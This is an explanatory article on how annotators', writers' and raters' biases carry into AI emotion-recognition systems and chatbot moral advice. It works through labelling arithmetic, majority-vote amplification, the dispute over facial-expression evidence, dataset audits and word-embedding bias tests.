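# Human bias reproduced in AI emotion recognition and machine moral decision-making

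## What these systems do and where human judgement enters them

Emotion recognition software assigns a person an emotion label or score based on a face, a voice or a piece of text. Machine moral decision-making software chooses, recommends or rates actions in situations that call for moral judgement. Most current systems of both kinds are machine-learning models, which developers build by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs match examples, rather than by writing out rules. The examples come from people. Annotators mark which faces look angry, forum users argue about who behaved badly, visitors to a website vote on dilemmas, and paid raters compare a chatbot's answers. Researchers ask how much of these people's prejudice, error and local custom ends up in the model, whether training strengthens it, and whether the model shows biases that people do not have.

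### Two cases

A webcam on a call-centre desk takes a still picture of a worker. The employer's software sends it to Rekognition, the image-analysis service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which returns emotion labels with confidence scores from 0 to 100, such as ANGRY at 81 and CONFUSED at 12. *Emotion*, the AWS reference page for this output, warns that the prediction "is not a determination of the person's internal emotional state", since a person who makes a sad face may not be sad. Outside Rekognition, a supervisor reads the score, or an alert goes off above a threshold the employer chose, and the worker is spoken to about it.

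It would be illegal for an employer in the European Union to do this. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's page on the EU's AI Act, gives nearly the same example of a banned use, in which call centres track their employees' anger by webcam and voice. The ban protects workers and students. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that an employer may still use such a system on customers, though the law then treats the system as high-risk.

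In an invented but ordinary case of machine moral decision-making, an employee tells a chatbot that a colleague has been claiming expenses for trips she never made, adds that the colleague has two children and a large mortgage, and asks whether to report her. The input is this account, anything the employee typed earlier, and any standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. The output is a few paragraphs of advice. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) sorts such answers into explicit verdicts, perspectives without a verdict, and refusals. The employee then reports the colleague or keeps quiet. The colleague, who has the most to lose, is not part of the conversation and cannot correct the employee's account.

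Ayad and Mitra point out that people used to take questions like this to online forums such as Reddit, and many now take them to chatbots. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes users who open with "Should I…?" in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), and careers are one of the two largest topics. Many users also report following the advice, according to *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026).

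### Reading emotions from faces, voices and text

Systems that analyse faces first find the head in the picture and draw a box round it. A neural network then turns the pixels inside the box into a score for each emotion on a fixed list. Voice systems use pitch, loudness and pace, and sometimes a transcript. Text systems use only the words and perhaps the emoji. Stark and Hoey (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, call all such material proxy data, because it stands in for an emotional state that the developers cannot record directly. They also list gait, blood flow and skin conductivity.

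Employers use emotion recognition on voices, faces and text. The insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents, the service MorphCast scores faces in video meetings, and add-ons for the messaging program Slack rate the sentiment of internal chat, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. EU law defines emotion recognition systems more narrowly. They must use biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, and the European Commission's guidelines leave written text outside the ban on workplace emotion recognition. Language models also perform a related task called emotion attribution, which is predicting what a described person would feel in a described event, without facial or vocal data.

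Each of these programs needs a list of emotions to choose from, and many of the lists go back to the psychologist Paul Ekman. Ekman argued that people everywhere share the basic emotions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and that each has its own recognisable expression. He later added contempt, as Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* recounts. His teacher Silvan Tomkins had counted nine innate affects, including interest, shame and distress. Amazon's labels are Ekman's six plus "calm", "confused" and "unknown". Hume AI's *Facial expression*, the manual for a commercial model, lists 48 expressions, including nostalgia and "empathic pain". The AI Act gives eleven examples of emotions, including embarrassment and satisfaction but not fear. Many products still use Ekman's six, although critics have widely challenged the theory behind them,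 as The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance* notes.

Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen also produced the Facial Action Coding System, which describes a face without naming any emotion. It codes the movements of specific facial muscles as action units (AUs). AU4 lowers the brow, AU6 raises the cheeks and AU12 pulls up the corners of the lips, so a broad smile is AU12, often with AU6. Hume AI's model can report the intensity of each action unit next to its emotion scores. Inferring "happiness" from AU6 and AU12, or "anger" from a lowered brow and tightened lips, requires a theory of emotion. Some developers write that inference as an explicit rule. Others train a network straight from pictures to emotion words, so nobody can identify where the system infers an emotion from a movement. Under the AI Act, software that merely detects a smile or a frown falls outside the definition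 of emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion.

### Kinds of moral machine

*The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) divides machines with moral consequences into implicit and explicit moral machines. An implicit moral machine does not try to solve a moral dilemma, but its mistakes can hurt people. One example is a medical program that makes a wrong diagnosis. An explicit moral machine has to settle a moral conflict, either as its main job or because it will encounter one, as a content-moderation system does when free speech conflicts with the duty to suppress abuse. By this division, the anger detector in the call centre is an implicit moral machine, and the chatbot is an explicit one, at least during the conversation about expenses.

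Developers have built machines that make explicit moral judgements in three main ways. One is to collect short descriptions of everyday acts, ask crowd workers whether each act is acceptable, and train a language model to predict the workers' answers. The best-known example is Delphi, a research system from the Allen Institute for AI. A user types in an act, such as "ignoring a phone call from a friend", and Delphi returns a brief verdict.

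Another way is to fit a model to votes on dilemmas, such as those that the Moral Machine website gathered about whom a driverless car should spare. Here the mathematics is simple enough to set out. The designer describes each possible outcome by a few features, for instance how many people die, how old they are and whether they were crossing legally. Each feature gets a weight, and the weighted features add up to a score *s* for the outcome. A common model then takes the probability that a voter prefers outcome A to outcome B to be

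P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded votes most probable. The model can then rank outcomes that no one voted on, if the designer's features describe them. A feature the designer left out has no weight, however much voters cared about it.

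General chatbots are the third kind, and probably the one most people now use. Their developers built them to answer all sorts of questions, not specifically to give moral advice. Their answers aren't limited to a fixed list of verdicts. An answer may include competing reasons or a request for more facts, and it may change if the user pushes back.

### From data to deployment

People start shaping the result when they choose the categories, before there is any data. A team that gives annotators six emotion words will get a model with six outputs, and a face that is merely concentrating will be given one of those six labels. Stark and Hoey observe that the choice of proxy data often follows from the designers' theory of emotion. Convenience matters too. Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, told Scientific American that engineers took to Ekman's work because a limited set of expressions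 and emotions suits what their tools can do. Moral categories shape results in the same way. The Reddit forum from which Ayad and Mitra drew their seed cases has four verdicts: the writer is in the wrong, the other side is, everybody is, or nobody is. None of them lets a commenter withhold judgement until the other side has been heard.

People then choose which cases to collect. Face pictures may come from actors, paid volunteers or the web, and posed expressions differ from spontaneous ones. The German company Retorio, whose software scores job applicants' personality from video, told Scientific American that it had spent years compiling short interview clips from paid volunteers. A collection with many smiling women and few smiling men has a composition bias, even if every label in it is fair. For moral dilemmas, the designer writes the situations and the voters choose whether to take part.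 Building a test set involves similar choices. Ayad and Mitra kept only low-stakes quarrels on which no verdict had won more than 60 per cent of the votes, and then had a language model write 690 new, similar queries.

Human judgement is easiest to see at the labelling stage, when an annotator looks briefly at a face and picks a word for it. Microsoft's *Emotion Recognition for MS Cognitive Services*, a project page from 2015, describes having more than ten crowd workers tag each image. Suppose that of ten taggers, six choose anger, three disgust and one sadness. A majority rule stores "anger" and discards the disagreement. Microsoft instead trained on the whole distribution, which here would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Either way, the model learns what onlookers said. Hume AI says that each of its scores indicates how far a human rater would identify that expression in the sample. If annotators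 call the same scowl "angry" on one person and "focused" on another, depending on who is scowling, the data have an annotation bias.

An independent check would need ground truth, the correct answer for each case. Zenus, a Texas company that sells crowd analysis, has sought this by asking people how they felt when the picture was taken. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for the expenses question.

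A chatbot's training begins with pretraining, which uses no labels. A developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and trains it to predict each next word, or fragment of a word, from those before it. The model gives every candidate a probability, and each adjustment raises the probability of the one the writer used. If the model is given the sentence "After she reported her colleague, the whole office called her a…", its continuation will depend on how people have written about informers, who are called "hero" in some sources and "snitch" in others. People wrote that text, and other people decided which sites to include and what to filter out, though none of them set out to teach the model a view of workplace loyalty. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant.

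Fine-tuning turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers train it further on sample answers, and then on ratings. Usually, a rater sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, often with the same formula as for votes on dilemmas, except that *s* is now the score of an answer. The developer then trains the chatbot towards answers that score highly. The same ratings shape both the chatbot's manners and its morals, since a rater may prefer a warm answer to a blunt one, or "talk to her first" to "report her".

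Some of the raters are now AI models. To make Claude less prone to flatter people who ask about their relationships, Anthropic had it write two responses to each of a set of artificial scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against a document the company calls a constitution. Anthropic states in *Claude's Constitution* that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". With this method, human judgement enters earlier, through the staff who write the principles and, less visibly, through the text and ratings used to train the grader.

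The final judgement is the threshold for action, which the customer often sets. In guidance on matching faces, a different function of Rekognition, AWS tells customers that their choice of threshold determines how many misidentifications they get. Emotion scores require the same decision. A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate, the share of cases without an emotion in which the system reports that emotion, but the system also misses more of the people who do show it. Hume AI's software by default analyses three frames of video a second, or 10,800 an hour. If a program wrongly reported anger in one per cent of those frames, it would report anger 108 times an hour for a worker who never looked angry. With the same software, an employer who acts on any single frame would get very different results from one who waits for ten unbroken seconds of reported anger.

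Chatbots have no such setting for the user, but their makers decide how readily they should give a verdict. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about the company's written rules for its models, says the models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid confident verdicts when it has heard only one side of a story. People at each company chose these moral positions about advice.

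### Three meanings of "bias"

Writers on these systems use one word for three different faults, and a system can have any of them without the others.

Bias most commonly means prejudice about groups. A program that reads emotion from faces is biased in this sense if it scores the same expression as angrier on a Black man than on a white man. A chatbot is biased if it more firmly advises reporting the colleague when only her name is changed. The natural test is to change the group and keep everything else the same, which is much easier with a paragraph of text than with a face.

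Psychologists also use "bias" for systematic errors of reasoning, which need not involve any group. One example is omission bias, a preference for inaction. The chatbot might advise the employee not to send a report about the expenses, but also advise against withdrawing the report if it were due to go out automatically. It favours inaction in both cases, even though the outcomes are reversed. A cruder error is yes–no bias, a tendency to favour one of those two answers. A model that leans towards "no" may give that answer to both "Should I report her?" and "Should I keep quiet?" These answers contradict each other, so the bias can be detected without knowing which one is right.

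The remaining meaning of bias is presenting one population's ranking of values as the answer for everyone. A chatbot could treat every name alike and never contradict itself, yet always put duty to the employer above loyalty to a workmate, because the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers mostly rank them that way. People elsewhere may rank them differently. Emotion labels can have the same bias when annotators from one country decide what a face from another expresses. Detecting it requires asking the other population, because swapping names or rewording the question will not reveal it.

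## Why fitting human judgements also fits human errors

If annotators share a prejudice, a model trained well on their labels will learn it too, and better training will reproduce it more closely. To state this precisely, let X be the case, such as a picture of a face or a description of an act, Y the label an annotator gave it, and Z the group of the person shown or described. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label for a given case, in practice the share of annotators who would choose it.

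### What training converges on

Most classifiers learn by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy. For each example the penalty is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the label the annotator chose. Take a face that six of ten taggers called angry, and count the other four votes as "not angry". If the model gives anger a probability of q, its average penalty on that face is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

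The penalty is lowest where 0.6/q equals 0.4/(1 − q), at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67 using natural logarithms. If the man in the picture was only concentrating, and a better model detected this and gave anger a probability of 0.1, its penalty would be 1.42, more than twice as high. Further training would push that probability back towards 0.6.

The same thing happens with any case and any number of labels. The average penalty has a fixed part, which reflects how much the annotators disagree, and a part that grows as the model's probabilities move away from theirs. The second part is zero only when the model's probabilities match the annotators'. Given enough examples, a flexible enough network and training that finds the best settings, the outputs therefore approach P(Y|X), the probability that annotators give each label Y to a case X. The penalty does not include Y*, the label that the case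 ought to have.

A model can learn annotators' biases about sex or age without being given either as a label. A face usually shows a person's sex and rough age, and the names and pronouns in a story reveal a good deal about its characters. If annotators call a certain scowl angry on 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, a model that sees whole faces can learn both rates, even if the data has no "sex" column.

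### Skewed pictures and skewed labels

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, call a dataset unbiased if its joint distribution of cases and labels matches reality. That distribution is a product:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X).

Composition bias is a distortion of P(X), the mix of cases that someone collected. Annotation bias is a distortion of P(Y|X), what people said about each case. To pin down annotation bias for faces, Chen and Joo compare only pictures with the same facial movements. "Happy" labels are unbiased between men and women if

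P(happy | AU6, AU12, man) = P(happy | AU6, AU12, woman),

where AU6 is the raised cheeks and AU12 the raised lip corners.

The comparison has to hold the facial movements fixed because the two biases can hide each other. For example, a collection might contain 1,000 women, 400 of them smiling, and 1,000 men, 500 of them smiling. Annotators label 90 per cent of the smiling women and 15 per cent of the unsmiling women "happy". For men, the figures are 82 and 8 per cent. Both sexes receive 450 "happy" labels, so comparing the totals would not reveal either bias.

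A developer now balances the images so that half of each sex is smiling. The women get 525 "happy" labels and the men still get 450, so the totals look worse than before. Balancing removes the composition bias but not the annotation bias, because it changes how often each kind of picture occurs without changing any picture's label.

Balancing the training set is still worth doing. With unlimited data and perfectly clear pictures, its makeup would hardly matter, since the model could learn the right rate for each face separately. But in real pictures, faces are often blurred or half turned away, and the model then relies on what is usual for similar-looking people. If most of the women in its training set were smiling, it will tend to label a woman "happy" when her mouth is unclear.

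*Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) describes a common distinction between two types of dataset bias, representational bias, which is a lack of demographic variety, and stereotypical bias, which is a correlation between groups and labels. The second category is too broad here because a link between "woman" and "happy" could come from the choice of pictures or from the labelling, and the two need different repairs.

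Chen and Joo's definition has its own limitations. It treats the action units as a neutral record of the face, although the software that detects them was trained on human coders' labels. It also concerns expressions rather than feelings, so if women who smile in a certain way really were happy more often than men who smile the same way, an annotator who knew every person's true feelings would fail the test.

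### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The usual defence against bad labels is to ask more people. Suppose annotators score a face for anger from 0 to 10, and write annotator i's score as

t + b + e(i),

where t is the right score, b is an error that all the annotators share, and e(i) is that annotator's own slip. Averaging over independent annotators shrinks the slips in proportion to the square root of their number, so with 41 people the typical slip falls to less than a sixth of its size. The shared error b stays exactly as it was. And since the labels only ever reveal t + b, no amount of staring at them will tell a developer how much of the sum is error.

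Even a weak correlation between annotators' errors limits how much error averaging can remove. If any two annotators' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of the average of n annotators is that of a single annotator multiplied by ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. When ρ is 0.1, averaging 41 annotators reduces the variance only as much as averaging about eight independent ones, and a crowd of any size reduces it no more than ten independent ones would.

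According to Chen and Joo, people who build large image datasets have generally treated annotators' mistakes as random noise, which averaging would correct. They doubt the mistakes are random, because untrained annotators bring the same cultural stereotypes to the task. Psychologists had already found that observers see women's faces as happier than men's when the smiles are equally intense, and Chen and Joo then measured such gaps in several datasets collected from the web.

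Voting can be worse than averaging. Take an ambiguous face in two versions, one a woman's and one a man's, alike in every movement. Each annotator says "happy" with probability 0.55 for the woman and 0.45 for the man. Forty-one annotators vote, and the dataset stores the majority's answer. "Happy" wins if at least 21 choose it, and the chance of that is the binomial sum

Σ C(41, k) p^k (1 − p)^(41 − k), for k from 21 to 41.

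With p = 0.55 the sum is 0.741, and with p = 0.45 it is 0.259. A tilt of 10 percentage points in the individual annotators has become a gap of 48 points in the stored labels. The gap grows with the size of the panel:

| Annotators per face | "Happy" for the woman | "Happy" for the man | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 15.0 |
| 11 | 63.3% | 36.7% | 26.6 |
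| 41 | 74.1% | 25.9% | 48.2 |
| 101 | 84.4% | 15.6% | 68.8 |

This is the arithmetic of Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If jurors are independent and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a large jury is almost always right. When each juror is more likely to be wrong, a majority vote makes errors more common. If the woman and the man were both in fact happy, the vote would raise the rate of correct labels from 55 to 74 per cent for her and lower it from 45 to 26 per cent for him.

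These figures assume that there are only two labels, that every annotator has the same bias, and that their votes are independent given the face and its sex. If the annotators all copied one colleague, the gap would stay at 10 points, so real panels probably fall in between. The face also has to be ambiguous, with the two probabilities on either side of one half. If annotators call an obvious smile happy 95 per cent of the time on a woman and 85 per cent on a man, the majority almost always says "happy" for both, and the gap disappears. Majority voting therefore removes the bias for obvious expressions and exaggerates it for ambiguous ones. Chen and Joo describe a face dataset, RAF-DB, with about 40 annotators per image, so panels of this size do exist.

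A developer can avoid the majority vote by training on the full spread of answers, as Microsoft did. The model then gives the woman's face a 0.55 chance of being happy and the man's 0.45, so the gap stays at its original 10 points. But many applications display only the most likely label. They label every such woman "happy" and every such man "not happy", a gap of 100 points, which is the same result as a majority vote by an infinitely large panel. Language models can exaggerate a bias in the same way. If 55 per cent of writers would call an informer a snitch and 45 per cent a hero, a chatbot that always picks the likelier word will write "snitch" every time, whereas one that draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities will keep the 55–45 split.

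### Is there a right answer about an emotion?

For emotions, Y* seems to stand for a plain fact, since the worker in front of the webcam was either angry or not. But it is hard to find out which without relying on somebody's opinion.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on Ekman's six emotions. They call inferring anger from a scowl a reverse inference. This inference requires P(anger | scowl), while an experiment that provokes anger and films the face measures P(scowl | anger). They set four conditions for the inference: angry people must scowl often (reliability), people who are not angry must seldom scowl (specificity), both must hold across situations and cultures (generalizability), and there must be good evidence that the people were really angry (validity).

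The probability that a person scowls when angry can differ greatly from the probability that a person is angry when scowling. Suppose a worker is angry 5 per cent of the time, and scowls in 30 per cent of her angry moments and 5 per cent of her other moments. Only 24 per cent of her scowls then come from anger. The other 76 per cent might come from concentration, confusion or bright light.

To assess reliability, Barrett and colleagues used a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. People made the predicted expression in about 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, and the correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.31. Both figures count as weak evidence by the cut-offs they adopted. They couldn't give an overall figure for specificity because most studies don't report how often people make the expression without the emotion.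 Individual cases are discouraging, though, such as a study of 55 winning judo fighters in which only eight gave the full smile with raised cheeks, all while interacting with other people.

People's faces match the textbook expressions much more closely when researchers ask them to pose. When participants from several countries posed anger, fear and surprise, the match was moderate to strong. Barrett and colleagues point out that a pose may reflect a stereotype about expressions more than how a person behaves. If the actors and annotators who produce training data share that stereotype, they will agree closely, and a model can score very well on their pictures while learning little about how angry people look.

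Barrett and colleagues found no pattern in the body or brain that reliably identifies a single emotion. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Most experimenters therefore ask participants how they feel. Participants have access to more than the face, which gives self-report an advantage over a stranger's guess, but they can be unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words. Barrett and colleagues conclude in their review that every measured link between faces and emotions rests on some kind of human agreement, which researchers often call "accuracy".

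Barrett and colleagues say that their review is not a verdict on basic emotion theory, the tradition that goes back to Ekman. Few of the theory's defenders now hold that each emotion has a single facial expression. They describe a typical expression with variations around it, and many of them complain that critics consider only six emotions and only the face, when people also use their voices and bodies. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* lists several of the defenders' explanations for why an expected expression may be missing, including social rules about what to show, efforts to control a feeling, cultural accents and differences in people's facial muscles. Such explanations may rescue the theory, but they are less help to the call centre, because its software analyses the worker's face without any information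 about what she is holding back.

Researchers still disagree about how reliably emotions occur with their predicted expressions. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that emotion and expression occurred together at an average rate of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included, with a correlation of 0.30 for intensity. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably come with their predicted faces. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same analysis. According to that paper, the association is up to one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and would be larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had not left out some studies, such as those of amusement.

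Much of this dispute is about what standard to judge the correlation by. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable support for a psychological theory but a poor basis for judging one person. For example, a supervisor might guess that whichever of two workers scowls more is angrier. If feelings and expressions both followed bell curves, that correlation would make the guess right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

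Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence for regularity across cultures in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*. They used machine learning to analyse recordings of real-life behaviour and found that the links between sixteen expressions and the situations in which they occur were 70 per cent preserved across twelve regions of the world. This makes it hard to maintain that expressions are arbitrary local customs. But the evidence is about situations, so an expression typical of weddings does not show whether a particular guest is happy.

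Researchers have not agreed on what they are trying to measure. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (2025) lists four rival views of emotions: as innate responses, mental constructs, evaluations of a situation or self-organising states. A developer who needs ground truth soon will probably settle for self-report or the annotators' consensus, and should say which.

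### Testing without an answer key

Researchers have no instrument for checking whether a moral judgement is correct, not even a doubtful one like those used in emotion research. Some philosophers think there is a fact about whether an employee ought to report her colleague's expenses and others deny it, but neither side can offer a way to check the answer without relying on human judgement. When developers report the accuracy of a model that labels acts as acceptable or wrong, they normally mean its agreement with the people who labelled the test cases.

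Testers can still find faults without knowing the right answer. For example, they can describe the same situation to the model in two ways and see whether its advice changes. They can also test for yes–no bias by asking opposite questions, one about reporting and one about keeping quiet. If those are the only options, the probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to one. A total of only 0.5 means that the model leans towards "no".

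This test assumes that the descriptions are equivalent, which someone has to judge. If the employee could first talk to her colleague, two noes are coherent advice. The same problem arises when testers swap action for inaction. Many people, including some moral philosophers, think that stopping a report and failing to send one differ morally even when the results are identical, so they won't accept that a model is wrong to treat them differently. Consistency also proves very little, because a model that recommended reporting every colleague, in every wording, would pass the test.

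Another such test is to swap an irrelevant attribute, such as the person's group. Chen and Joo describe two formal versions. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would be the same if the person belonged to a different group. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar probabilities, though Chen and Joo note that it is hard to choose how to measure similarity. Their definition of annotation bias takes the same form, with action units as the measure of similarity.

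Someone must first decide which attributes are irrelevant. Few would defend a harsher verdict on the colleague because of her ethnicity, but it is less clear whether her age should matter, and even less clear whether her two children and mortgage should. The tester must also be able to change one attribute without changing others, which is difficult when a first name hints at age and class as well as sex. Equal treatment also does not guarantee quality, since software that reported anger in every face would treat everyone alike.

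The remaining measure is how far a model's answers are from the views of a stated population. Testers ask a sample of people the same questions as the model and compare the two sets of answers, for instance by adding up the percentage-point differences for each option and halving the total. If 60 per cent of people would report the colleague and 40 per cent would not, a model that splits 75 to 25 is 15 points away. A model that always gives the majority's answer is further away, at 40 points.

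To use this measure, testers need a representative sample of a population whose views are a suitable target for the question. For example, a service that advises people in one country on its local etiquette should presumably match what people there think. But like the training penalty, the measure is smallest when the model reproduces P(Y|X) as people gave it, including their prejudice. Suppose the population calls the ambiguous face from the earlier example happy 55 per cent of the time when it is a woman's and 45 per cent when it is a man's. A model that copies both figures has a distance of zero. A model that gives both faces 50 per cent is fairer but scores worse, because it is 5 points off each time.

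If a population judges two groups differently, no model, however capable, can both treat the groups equally and match the population's judgements perfectly. A model that gives the same figure for both faces must miss at least one of the population's figures by at least half the gap between them. A tester who wants to measure both equal treatment and agreement with the population has to decide which takes priority, because the survey results don't determine that choice.

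## What the training data contain: face labels, texts and moral votes

### Faces collected from the web

Much research on reading emotion from faces relies on a few public collections of web images, so a skew in one can affect many models. Hosseini and colleagues examined four. AffectNet, the largest, has nearly a million images, about half of them labeled by human annotators. ExpW has over 90,000, Fer2013 about 36,000 and RAF-DB about 30,000. The labels in all four include Ekman's six emotions and "neutral". Hosseini and colleagues used the program DeepFace to estimate the age, gender and race of the people pictured.

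DeepFace classed about 59 per cent of the faces as White and 1.9 per cent as Indian. It estimated that 98.6 per cent were between the ages of 16 and 53, which leaves almost no children or older people. This may be partly an error in the estimates, because if DeepFace tends to guess ages near the middle, it would put too few faces at either end of the range. The emotion labels are also uneven, with 42 per cent of the images labelled "happy" and 2 per cent "disgust".

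The labels also differ by sex. Angry men make up 6.6 per cent of all the images and angry women 1.4 per cent. Men appear in 62.1 per cent of the images and women in 37.8 per cent, so the share of men's images with the label "angry" is 6.6/62.1, or about 11 per cent. For women it is 1.4/37.8, or about 4 per cent. The same division gives the other rates:

| Label | Share of men's images | Share of women's images |
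|---|---|---|
| Happy | 35% | 53% |
| Neutral | 31% | 23% |
| Sad | 11% | 9% |
| Angry | 11% | 4% |

These gaps could come entirely from which pictures the collectors found. A web search for angry faces may return mostly footballers, politicians and film villains, in which case the men in the collection do scowl more often and the annotators labelled them fairly. But biased labelling could produce the same gaps. If 12 per cent of the pictures of each sex showed a scowl, and annotators called 88 per cent of the men's scowls angry but only 31 per cent of the women's, the totals would again be about 11 and 4 per cent. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare faces with the same muscle movements, as Chen and Joo did in their action-unit test.

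A third possibility is that DeepFace may have counted some angry women as angry men. It estimates a person's sex from the same face that shows the expression, so this would happen if a lowered brow makes it more likely to classify a face as male. Hosseini and colleagues argue that using the same estimator throughout keeps comparisons between datasets valid. That argument doesn't apply to comparisons between expressions, and they warn that the estimator's errors may be related to the attributes they study.

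About 7 per cent of Black faces are labelled "angry", compared with 8 per cent of White and 11 per cent of Middle Eastern faces, which is not the pattern a stereotype of Black anger would predict. This is only weak evidence that the labelling is fair. If the collection contains unusually many smiling Black people, the overall rate could be low even if Black people who weren't smiling were too readily labelled angry.

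Hosseini and colleagues also give each dataset a single bias score out of 100, from 27.9 for Fer2013 to 30.4 for AffectNet. These scores are less reliable than the plain counts. One of the seven measures behind them is how much a person's sex reveals about the label. Their published formula for this measure gives about 2 out of 100 when applied to the pooled counts above, but they report 26 to 33 for the separate datasets. Pooling might lower the figure a little, but hardly by that much.

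Their more useful point is that some measures can understate bias against small groups. If 5 per cent of a population always receive the same label and the other 95 per cent receive two labels equally often, a measure that weights groups by size gives the dataset a bias of 0.09 out of 1, while one that counts each group equally gives 0.50. An auditor who uses only the size-weighted measure could approve a dataset that treats a minority very badly.

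Even a perfect audit of the images would not establish how a trained model behaves. Hosseini and colleagues trained seven neural networks on the four datasets combined, and the networks' bias scores ranged from 14.6 to 19.0, on a different scale from the dataset scores. Because all seven used the same images, the differences must come from the networks' design and training. Some of the skew was also smaller in the networks' results than in the data. The data contain 19 times as many happy faces as disgusted ones, but the networks recognised happiness only about three times as reliably as disgust.

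### Associations between words

Ordinary text has no emotion or morality labels to count, so researchers needed another way to measure the attitudes in it. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted the Implicit Association Test to do this. The original test measures how fast people sort words into categories. Most people are faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do.

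The text version replaces reaction times with word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that a program gives to each word so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A tester picks two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word *w* then gets a score:

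s(w) = average cosine with the pleasant words − average cosine with the unpleasant words.

Suppose "rose" scores 0.2, "tulip" 0.1, "moth" −0.1 and "wasp" −0.2. The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.30. Dividing by the standard deviation of all four scores, 0.158, gives an effect size of 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. To see whether chance could produce this, the tester assigns two words to each group in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Only the original grouping, out of six, gives a difference that large, so the p-value is one in six. Four words are far too few to rule out chance, and Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used 25 flowers and 25 insects.

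They reproduced the flower result and then ran the same test on people's names. European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, and men's names were closer to career words and women's to family words. They also found a correlation of about 0.9 between how strongly the text associated an occupation with women and the share of US workers in that occupation who were women. This makes the word "bias" ambiguous here, because an embedding that puts "nurse" near "woman" may have picked up a prejudice, an employment statistic or both, and the test can't separate them.

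Later work has mostly confirmed the associations. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the test with much larger lists of emotional words and again found European-American names more pleasant, although it found no clear difference between men's and women's names. The original tests could only detect prejudices that someone had thought to test for, and an American researcher might never think of caste, for example. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes an algorithm that generates the tests itself. The algorithm found racial, gender, religious and age associations, which largely matched human stereotypes in a crowdsourcing study.

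Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan presented their results as imprints of the text, but bias scores can also depend on how a researcher trains the embedding. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that, for another popular bias measure, the training settings often mattered more than the choice of text. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) found that changing the length of the lists of numbers that represent words also changed the measured bias, in no consistent direction. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects on psychological grounds that people write down both opinions they openly hold and associations they are unaware of, so a score from text mixes the two, even though the test originated in research on implicit bias.

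A word embedding is also much simpler than a chatbot. It gives "snitch" the same list of numbers wherever the word occurs, while a modern language model represents the word differently in each sentence. Developers then fine-tune the model, which may suppress an association in its answers without removing it from the network. The word tests are good evidence that ordinary text contains prejudices a program can learn, but they don't show how a chatbot will advise the employee about her colleague's expenses.

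### "Do" and "don't" in language models

Jentzsch and colleagues applied the same idea to moral questions in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like moral choices* (2019). They used a program that turns whole sentences into lists of numbers. They measured how similar a question such as "Should I kill people?" was to an affirmative answer and to a negative one, then subtracted the negative answer's score from the affirmative answer's. A positive result counted as a "do" and a negative one as a "don't". Averaging over several phrasings of the question reduced the influence of any single wording.

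Schramowski and colleagues refined the method in *Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases* (2022). They took the model's representations of acts, some plainly good and some plainly bad, and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the direction along which these representations varied most. The good acts lay towards one end and the bad acts towards the other. The researchers could then score a new act by its position on this line, and the scores broadly followed people's ratings. Nobody had trained the model on moral labels, so it must have learned the distinction from text.

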